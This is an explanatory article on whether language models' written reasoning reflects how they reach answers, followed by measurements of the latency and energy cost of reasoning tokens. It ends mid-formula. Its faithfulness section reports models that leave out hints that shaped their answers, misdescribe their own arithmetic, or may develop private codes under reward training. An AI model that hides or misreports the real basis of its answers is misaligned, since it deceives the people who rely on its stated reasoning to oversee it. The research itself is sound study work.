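Suppose a model uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, writes out the steps, and answers 21. If it would have answered 21 without writing anything first, the steps didn't change the answer. If it needs to write something first but a row of dots works as well as the steps, it needed the extra computation that comes with producing more text, but not the numbers in the steps. If it remembered 21 from its training text and wrote steps to match, the mathematics is correct but the steps don't show how it got the answer.

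The content of the written steps usually matters a great deal to the answer when a model can't solve the problem in a single pass, but often matters little when the problem is easy. Even useful steps can leave out something that determined the answer.

### Cutting the working short and planting mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for later tests. They prompted a chat model with 175 billion parameters to reason step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 workings for each question, mostly three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

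1. They cut the working off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
2. They replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, and let the model continue from there.
3. They had a language model reword the first part of the working without seeing the question, and let the original model continue.
4. They replaced the whole working with dots.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original working, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model evidently used the false number, because it calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

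The written steps mattered much more on some tasks than on others. The last two columns of the table give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the steps or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without working | Accuracy with working | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
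| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the school science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without its working. On the algebra questions, the full working changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the logic questions, the working changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

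Rewording the text hardly affected accuracy. That counts against the idea that the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If the model gives the same answer after a mistake is planted in its working, it may have ignored the working, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it in later sentences. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A stronger model can answer more of the same questions without written steps, so its answers to those questions depend less on them.

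More recent tests on reasoning models show the same sensitivity to content. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment on four Qwen3 models with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The experiment took questions the models had answered correctly and replaced the right answer in the written steps with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the final answers then became wrong, although the models could still read all the source paragraphs. In 28% to 42% of cases, the model gave the planted title as its answer. Deleting steps made only 5% to 16% of answers wrong.

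In *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted text from the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. The model solved 92.8% of the MATH-500 problems with its complete reasoning, which averaged 3,529 tokens, and 90.6% with half of the tokens deleted. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains far more than the model needs.

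That is fair evidence that the written steps are redundant, but it doesn't show that their content has no effect on the answer. Long reasoning tends to repeat its results. If a one-token result appears five times, deleting half of the tokens at random has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing every copy. The model could also fill in missing steps while writing its answer.

### Finding the sentences that matter

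In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of single sentences in a model's written working. They used a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one working that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The workings averaged 144 sentences.

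For each sentence, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They set aside replacements that meant much the same as the original. Then they compared the final answers:

importance = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and Q(a) is the share when the original stays. The sum is over all answers.

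One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). In an invented example, a sentence proposing a check raises the share of continuations that answer 19 from 40% to 90%, while the rest answer 20. The sentence's importance is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. A sentence that leaves the shares unchanged scores 0.

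Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step scored highest. Sentences that carried out a calculation scored lower. But calculations ranked as most important when Bogdan and colleagues used the older method of interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer.

Both results can be right. Once the model has a plan, the calculation follows almost automatically, so deleting the calculation only makes the model write it again, though the answer may still depend on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back a deleted idea later in the working, so it measures a sentence's effect only in continuations where the sentence's content never returns.

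The ranking of sentences is based mainly on 20 workings from one model, on problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain. If a model always solves a problem, no single sentence could have much influence by this measure.

### Dots in place of words

If written steps help only because they give the model more tokens over which to compute, meaningless tokens should help too. Lanham and colleagues tested this with strings of dots and found no improvement on any of their eight tasks, even when the dots were as long as the longest written steps. Accuracy fell slightly on some tasks.

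Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots in place of written steps. They trained a small model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero, a problem that splits into many independent checks. With lists of 12 entries, the model scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

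The training had to be very specific. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half contained written sums of every pair, which showed the model a method it could carry out in parallel. A model trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. Training on workings in which later steps depended on earlier ones generally didn't teach the model to use dots either. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

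Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) put filler such as dots or counted numbers between a question and its answer, and included five solved examples that also contained filler. Neither model in the table had gone through reinforcement learning for written reasoning.

| Task | Model | Answering at once | With filler |
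|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

A question in the first task might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93. Brauer and colleagues also cite measurements by Ryan Greenblatt, who found that 300 counted numbers raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step recall questions from 18% to 34%. The figures for answering at once also show that large models can do a fair amount of multi-step work without writing anything down.

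Filler dots helped only when they came after the question. A transformer reads from left to right, so it can't work on the question while processing dots that come before it.

Filler doesn't always help. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a non-reasoning Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on three artificial tasks. Every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with the arithmetic task. On multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or colours reduced it to nearly zero. Filler never matched ordinary written reasoning.

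Some of the gain from written steps can come from the extra tokens alone, as Gekhman and colleagues found when they filled a model's thinking with "Let me think." The rest depends on the content of the steps. This fits the theory, in which filler such as dots adds parallel calculation but can't carry one step's result to the next.

### Training on workings from the wrong problem

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) poses a harder challenge to the idea that the meaning of the written steps matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Most of the models learned to write a log of A* before giving the path. A* is a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the most promising one next. A program can check every line of such a log, which nobody can do for pages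 of English.

The researchers then gave each maze in the training data the log of a different maze, but kept its own correct path. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes, with these results on new mazes of the same kind:

- With no log, it found a correct path for 10.0% of mazes.
- With correct logs, it found one for 79.9%.
- With swapped logs, it found one for 83.3%, although none of the logs it wrote was valid for the maze in question.

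On another type of maze, the model trained on swapped logs had a much larger lead, 89.1% to 56.2%. When only some of the logs were swapped, accuracy fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs help because they follow a consistent pattern, whether or not that pattern is correct.

On that second type of maze, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended on the path, so a correct path earned it whether or not the log was valid.

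*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, limits how far this result extends. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 22 + 1 gives 0. A model that always answers 0 scores about 15%.

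| Working in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Here the model that wrote swapped workings did slightly worse than the model with no working, and the average of 81.7% came mostly from short problems. On long problems, only workings with at least some relevant content helped. The mazes may have given a different result because a network can perhaps search a maze partly in parallel, so any extra tokens help, whereas each step in a chain of sums depends on the result of the previous one.

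On problems with 23 operations, the model trained on correct workings got 2,376 answers right, but 750 of those (31.6%) still had invalid workings. In 384 of these cases, the text and arithmetic looked fine, and the fault was visible only when the working was compared with the problem. At 15 operations, which is within the training range, the share of invalid workings was 0.5%.

The check rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value is right, and nearly half of the 750 workings failed because the program couldn't parse the text. Many of these workings may have been close to correct. Still, the models were trained only on valid workings, and their training didn't reward hiding anything, so the result is good evidence that reliability on familiar problems needn't carry over to harder ones.

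These are tiny models trained on one task each, and a large model has learned far more that it can use to solve a problem. But Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the mazes.

### Hints that the working leaves out

Other experiments test faithfulness by influencing the model's answer and checking whether its written steps mention the influence. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues built a bias into the worked examples in a prompt. One such bias would be to make the first option correct in every example. As Lanham and colleagues describe the result, the model's answer followed the bias while its written steps gave a different explanation.

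Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by planting hints in the questions. According to Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which the models revealed a hint they had relied on was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

Suppose a model answers B to a question but switches to C when a hint pointing to C is added, and its written steps give reasons for C without mentioning the hint. The steps leave out a cause of the answer, so people who read such steps to find out why a model did something can't assume they are complete.

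The rest of the working may still have contributed to the answer. The hint may have affected which steps the model wrote, and those steps may then have led it to C. Or the model may have settled on C at once and then written a justification. The text looks the same in both cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes a way to check whether written steps that a hint test has classed as unfaithful still contributed to the answer. It replaces all the steps with three dots. If the answer changes, the steps had contributed to it, though they may still describe the model's calculation wrongly. If the answer stays the same, the hint was probably enough to produce it.

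Hint experiments are also designed to give the model a shortcut. Difficult calculations usually have no shortcut, and a model that needs intermediate results has to write them somewhere.

### Steps inside the network

Researchers can also look for intermediate results in the network's internal activity. To complete a phrase such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first identify the singer internally, without writing the name, and then identify his mother. According to *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), models manage the first step fairly often but complete both steps less reliably.

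Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the layers. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Biran and colleagues, who found that the model does the first step in early layers and the second in later ones. When they copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of previously wrong answers became right. The model had apparently identified the singer too late for the remaining layers to look up the singer's mother. Writing down the singer's name would have solved the same problem, because the next pass starts again at the first layer.

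Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced two similar cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

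That explanation was false, but the model wrote it after the answer. It shows that a model can be wrong about its own methods. It is weaker evidence about steps written before the answer, because the model uses the digits in each step as input for the next.

Brauer and colleagues compared hidden and written steps directly. One of their problems gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. A model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which translates the activity in each layer into the token the model would produce if that layer were the last.

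With only dots in place of written steps, the intermediate values were spread across the dot positions, in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. On this task, the written steps therefore reflected when the model calculated each result, since the values were not all present from the start.

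The hidden values also affected the answer. The researchers took 409 pairs of equation problems and replaced the stored activity at the dots in one problem with that from the other. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the other problem's answer. Most of the changed answers were wrong for both problems, so the dots carried some of the calculation but probably not all of it.

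A model may also reach its answer well before it stops writing. Bogdan and colleagues had to exclude the end of each written solution, from the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Text after that point can check or present the answer but hardly ever changes it. Internal probes, small classifiers trained to read a value from a network's activity, can also look for an early answer, without interrupting the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it.

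### Vectors instead of words

If the written words only carry intermediate results, a model might not need them. In latent reasoning, a model passes on intermediate results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of tokens. It feeds its internal output straight back in, sometimes after a further transformation, and produces words only for the answer (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026). A vector can carry much more information than a token, but humans can't read it.

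Developers usually start from written reasoning. A method called Coconut gradually replaces written steps with vectors during training, while CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors. *INTACT* (2026) describes a separate approach in which developers gradually delete the written steps from the training examples, so that the model learns to write fewer or none.

It is unclear how often the vectors function as reasoning steps. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes a small model that could reach its answer only through the vectors. Interventions showed that the vectors held intermediate results of a search, which later steps reused. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a chemistry model. Replacing its vectors left overall scores largely unchanged, but removing them often lowered the scores. That model seems to need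 something in those positions, but not the particular content, much like the maze models with swapped logs.

Jiang and colleagues, who had deleted half the tokens from written steps, then replaced the steps entirely. They added a separate network with about 600 million parameters to a Qwen3 model. This network takes the model's internal activity for the question as input and produces 256 vectors in a single pass. Qwen3 then writes its answer from the question and the vectors. They trained only the added network, first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning.

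On average over five tests, the models scored slightly higher with the vectors than in Qwen3's non-thinking mode. The 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.9% to 48.4% and the 4-billion-parameter model from 54.1% to 55.0%. The change varied widely by test. The larger model gained 13 points on the GSM8K word problems but lost more than five on graduate-level science questions. Doubling the number of vectors to 512 lowered the smaller model's average to 46.9%.

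The comparison was with Qwen3 in non-thinking mode, under a limit of 1,024 tokens, so the result doesn't show that vectors can replace full written reasoning. The added network also received training on mathematics problems, which the non-thinking mode did not. Because the network produces all its vectors in one pass, it can't add sequential steps for a harder problem, as written reasoning can.

### The argument over the word "thinking"

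Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "thinking" or "reasoning". They accept that the tokens improve answers, but object to the belief that a user can read them as a logical path to the solution.

Training by reward doesn't require the steps to be valid. The maze experiments show that a model can write well-formed nonsense and get better results by doing so. When a model writes "aha", its next pass differs only in that the text now contains that word, even though the word suggests sudden insight. People who write "wait" or "hmm" may be reporting a state of mind, but a model trained on their text can copy those words without being in that state.

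Kambhampati and colleagues also cite experiments with people. In one, readers rated workings from DeepSeek-R1 the least interpretable, although they were the most useful for training another model. In another, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the working or a summary of it. These findings matter in practice whatever the tokens do inside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that users should get their confidence from checking the solution, and that developers should feel free to train models whose intermediate tokens nobody can read.

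One argument for keeping the word "reasoning" is that the written steps help produce the answer. If a model fails without its working, succeeds with it, and goes wrong in the expected way when someone changes a number in it, then the working is part of how the model solves the problem. The model in the television example calculated 6% because its text contained 20%. The word-problem models solved 83.3% of the 20-operation problems with relevant workings and 16.5% with irrelevant ones. On this view, reasoning means using intermediate results to reach a conclusion. It needn't resemble human thought, and the written steps needn't describe it completely. People also leave steps out of their notes and misreport how they reached a decision.

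The word "aha" may affect the answer even though the model's next pass differs only by that token. The same is true after a model writes "147" in Euclid's method, and the rest of the calculation depends on that number. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt or turning back had some of the largest effects on the final answer. Such a sentence may redirect the work even if it reports no feeling of insight.

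The two sides' strongest arguments don't contradict each other. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exempt from their criticism research into how the tokens help the model, and name the work of Bogdan's group as an example. Someone can also call the steps reasoning without believing they are a reliable explanation. The two sides disagree about whether the word "reasoning" misleads people into trusting the steps as an explanation, and the experiment on trust suggests that the text itself misleads people, whatever it is called.

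*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy that fits both sets of evidence. A person has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. The person would write down whatever the next round needed. The notes would be essential to the solution, but they would leave out most of the mental work and might be in a private code.

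Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each number is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program needs the first five to calculate 42, but the list doesn't show how it calculated any of them. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 whenever it read one. It would then be like a model that tracked the five cups in code words.

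The words in a model's written steps may carry their ordinary meaning, but nothing guarantees it. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test is evidence that they did in 2023, because paraphrasing would have broken a private code that depended on exact wording. Their model had not been trained by reward on long workings, and such training could encourage a private code. Outsiders can run the same test on open-weight reasoning models, but not on the leading American ones, whose developers withhold the original text of the reasoning.

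## Why thinking takes time and energy: measurements on servers

A server has to generate every thinking token, whether or not the words describe how the model reaches its answer. At 100 tokens per second, a long chain of reasoning with thousands of tokens takes tens of seconds, and the chips use electricity the whole time.

### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt. The server has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so each layer can process them at the same time. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time. Each token is part of the input for the next one, so the model can't start on token 501 until it has token 500, even with more chips.

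Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. All parameters are active except in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only part of the network. A model with 8 billion parameters, all active, therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100, a GPU chip that many data centres use for AI, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds.

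Fetching the weights from memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes each, the 8 billion weights occupy 16 GB, and the H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes (TB) a second. Reading them all once takes about 4.8 milliseconds, roughly 300 times as long. The chip has to repeat the read for each new token because the small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units can't hold all the weights. During prefill, one read can serve hundreds of prompt tokens.

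Servers make up for this by batching, which means generating the next token for many users in the same pass. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives this formula for the simplest case, with one chip, short texts and all parameters active:

time per token = max(W / B, 2Nb / C)

W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, N is the number of parameters, b is the number of requests in the batch, and C is the number of operations the chip can do per second. In the example, about 300 requests can share each read of the weights before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each user still gets about 200 tokens a second, and each token uses about 1/300 of the chip time it would with a single user.

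Real servers gain less from batching, partly because long texts and communication between chips add work that the formula leaves out. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost of processing by a factor of 2.6. Batching also reduces the memory savings of a mixture-of-experts model. If each token uses one eighth of the experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens will use almost 99% of them, so the chip has to read nearly all the weights.

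Measurements confirm that decoding takes most of the time. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, ran several kinds of agent on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. Decoding took 74.1% of the GPU's time and prefill 4.7%. The chip was idle for most of the rest. Erdil estimates that decoding short texts uses a chip's arithmetic capacity three to five times less efficiently than prefill, which helps explain why output tokens cost more than input tokens.

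### From tokens to seconds

The time a user waits for a complete answer is

latency = queueing + prefill + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) / generation speed

At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 3 seconds to write, and generating 6,000 thinking tokens first adds 60 seconds. The table includes an assumed half second for queueing and prefill together.

| | No thinking | 6,000 thinking tokens |
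|---|---|---|
| First token of any kind | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| First word of the answer | 0.5 s | 60.5 s |
| End of the answer | 3.5 s | 63.5 s |

Time to first token, a common measure of a service's speed, can be the same with and without thinking if the first thinking token counts. But a user who can't see the thinking has nothing to read for a minute. The complete answer takes about 18 times as long as it would without thinking, and the wait for its first word is about 120 times as long. Once the answer starts, the generation speed hardly matters to a reader. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes that even 10 tokens a second is faster than most people read.

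Generation speed also depends on how busy the server is. When Kim and colleagues ran question-answering agents one at a time, the server completed 0.10 questions a second. Running many at once raised this to 2.6, but each request took 2.1 times as long, on average across this task and an online shopping task.

For agents, the formula also needs a term for the time their tools take. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that total time is no longer proportional to the number of generated tokens. In Kim and colleagues' tests, tools accounted for 30.2% of the wait on average. A call to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds, while a click in a shopping site stored on the same machine took as little as 20 milliseconds.

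### The memory that thinking takes up

To write the next token, the model needs information about all the earlier ones. The server stores this information as two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. This store is called the key-value cache, and thinking tokens take up space in it just as prompt tokens do.

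Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parts of the attention mechanism) of size 128, and uses 2 bytes per number. One token then needs

2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes

or about 0.25 MB, where the first 2 is for keys and values. A text of 20,000 tokens takes up about 5 GB. If a server has 40 GB of memory left after loading the weights, it can hold about 160 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, but only eight of 20,000 tokens. Long thinking therefore leaves fewer users to share the cost of each read of the weights.

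The chip also has to read the cache again for every new token. Batching doesn't help, because each user has a separate cache. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters that stores about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache. The weights take up 244 GB, so with more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the chips read more cache than weights.

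Total cache reading grows with the square of the text's length. In the 60-layer example, writing 2,000 tokens from an empty cache requires about 0.5 TB of cache reads. Writing 20,000 tokens requires about 49 TB, a hundred times as much for ten times the tokens. Cache reads account for little of the time and energy that short workings take, but a very long working can take more time and energy per token than a short one. Some models are designed to reduce cache reading, such as DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token, a sixth of Mistral Large 2's, but has to do more arithmetic as a result.

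### Measured waits

In *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), reasoning made little difference to the waiting time of some agents and tripled it for others. The agents had to answer 500 questions about company finances, such as a firm's revenue in a certain quarter, and could search the web and a financial database.

| Model | Median wait, base mode | Median wait, reasoning mode | Accuracy, base mode | Accuracy, reasoning mode |
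|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 s | 31.2 s | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 s | 25.0 s | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2 s | 25.5 s | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 s | 44.5 s | 86.6% | 90.6% |

The waits include tool calls, which take time in both modes and make the ratios smaller. The modes also differed between companies, so the figures don't show that Claude or Gemini thinks faster than GPT. Gemini's base mode used a low level of thinking, because Google doesn't let users turn it off completely. Claude could think for at most 8,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 ran at high effort.

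Total token use rose by no more than about a fifth for any model, even though GPT-5.2's wait tripled. By the latency formula, the extra 21 seconds would correspond to about 2,100 thinking tokens at 100 tokens a second. GPT-5.2 used about 28,000 tokens per question, most of them probably text from the tools and earlier steps, which a model can read quickly. A small percentage increase in total tokens can therefore make the wait much longer if the model has to write the extra tokens.

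Thinking can slow a chatbot down much more. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four chatbots on eye charts. Most of the charts consisted of 61 letter Es, and the chatbot had to say which way each one pointed. The researchers compared each chatbot's Fast and Thinking modes:

- Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6%, and its median time rose from 8 to 85 seconds.
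- Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 64.4%, and its time from 11 to 46 seconds.
- GPT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, and its time rose from 70 to 104 seconds.

Claude's accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 78.9%.

The testers used a stopwatch, so the figures include the time they spent handling the chatbot as well as the time it took to write its answer. They also didn't always record the exact model version. A rise from 8 to 85 seconds is too large to be a timing error, but a small difference wouldn't mean much.

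Wasif and colleagues describe GPT's Fast mode as a capable single pass without a reasoning step, but it took 70 seconds, which makes that doubtful. Listing 61 directions takes a few hundred tokens at most, and Grok did it in 8 seconds. GPT may have done some hidden reasoning or image processing in Fast mode too. If so, the lack of improvement doesn't show that GPT could do the task without thinking.

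### Energy per query

Estimates of reasoning's energy use range from a few times to several hundred times that of answering without it. The most widely reported figure comes from AI Energy Score, a project led by Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The project found that reasoning models used, on average, 30 times as much energy to answer 1,000 prompts as models without reasoning or with it disabled (Fortune, 2025). An early version of Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) put the figure at 100 times. The project runs its tests on H100 GPUs and counts only the energy the GPUs use.

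Individual models differed far more than the average suggests. AllMind's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, a summary of the study, gives 18 watt-hours (Wh) per 1,000 prompts for Microsoft's Phi 4 with reasoning off and 9,462 Wh with it on. (A 10-watt light bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes.)

In *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (2025), Dauner and Socher used the same questions and hardware with two different baselines. They ran 14 models on an A100, and each model answered 500 questions twice, first as multiple choice and then in free text. They reported carbon emissions, assuming 480 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, so the energy used can be calculated from the emissions. Two of the models, both called Cogito, could run with reasoning on or off.

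In the multiple-choice round, the non-reasoning modes could write only one word, while the reasoning modes had no limit. Turning on reasoning increased the larger Cogito model's emissions from 8.20 to 411.72 grams, a factor of 50. In the free-text round, where neither mode had a limit, reasoning increased emissions by a factor of only about four to six. It raised the larger model's accuracy in that round only from 76.4% to 78.8%.

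The table shows the main results converted to energy per query. Kim and colleagues compare an ordinary chat reply with agents that may call a model dozens of times, so their figures don't isolate the effect of thinking.

| Comparison | Hardware | Lower figure | Higher figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4, reasoning off and on (AllMind) | H100 | 0.018 Wh | 9.5 Wh | about 530 |
| Slimmed-down DeepSeek-R1, off and on (AllMind) | H100 | 0.05 Wh | 7.6 Wh | about 150 |
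| Cogito 70B, multiple choice (Dauner and Socher) | A100 | 0.034 Wh | 1.7 Wh | 50 |
| Cogito 8B, free text (Dauner and Socher) | A100 | 0.23 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 6.6 |
| Llama 70B, chat and agents (Kim and colleagues) | Eight A100s | 2.55 Wh | 158 to 348 Wh | 62 to 137 |

Much of the variation in these ratios comes from the length of the answer without thinking. If a model thinks for 5,000 tokens before a 10-token answer, it writes about 500 times as much as it would without thinking. If it thinks for the same 5,000 tokens before a 1,000-token answer, it writes six times as much. A ratio in the hundreds usually means that the answer without thinking was very short.

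A model can also use a lot of energy without being trained to reason. AI Energy Score's leaderboard lists the base model gemma-3-4b-pt at 34 Wh per 1,000 queries in one class of tests and 11,811 Wh in another. Base models often don't stop when they should, so the second class probably allowed much longer outputs. SmolLM3-3B, with 3 billion parameters, used 12,791 Wh, more than the 9,462 Wh used by the much larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

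Batching also makes a large difference. On a busy server, many requests share the energy used to read the weights, but a request measured alone accounts for all of it. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates that a typical query to a large model in an efficient data centre uses 0.31 Wh, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It finds that well-known public figures based on less realistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

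Even so, the Microsoft study estimates that long reasoning and agents use more than ten times as much energy as a typical query, because they generate more tokens and fewer requests fit on a server at once. The study calculated this figure rather than measuring it. An earlier version by Lavista Ferres, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, describes a calculation based on the number of tokens a server with H100s can generate, with an allowance for the rest of the data centre. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in low figures for ordinary queries, though that wouldn't explain a high figure for reasoning.

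The choice of what to count matters most when someone multiplies a figure by millions of users. Kim and colleagues calculate that 71.4 million queries a day to their most demanding agent would require about one gigawatt. They leave out cooling and other equipment, which lowers the estimate, but they also assume no batching, which raises it, possibly by much more.

They also found that a small model with more reasoning can use less energy than a large one. An agent that explored many possible solutions got 80% of questions right with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 82% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model used 23 Wh per question and the larger one 158 Wh.

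Newer measurements come from the University of Michigan, whose *AI energy use* (2026) introduces free software and a leaderboard for comparing models. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a version in February 2026 that added problem-solving with reasoning and tests on the B200, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest way to speed up generation is to divide a model among several chips, so that each has to read only part of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer with more chips. Beyond a certain number, adding chips makes generation slower. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of about 122 tokens a second with 48 H100 chips.

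For the same reason, faster memory does not speed up a model proportionally. Groq's chips read memory at up to 80 TB a second, about 24 times as fast as an H100, but in the 2024 data that Erdil used, Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia chips. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 MB, so a large model needs many of them. Smaller models are faster on any hardware. As a rule of thumb, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast.

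With speculative decoding, a large model can produce several tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it reads a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The acceptance rule gives every possible output exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

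If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, each round produces on average

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

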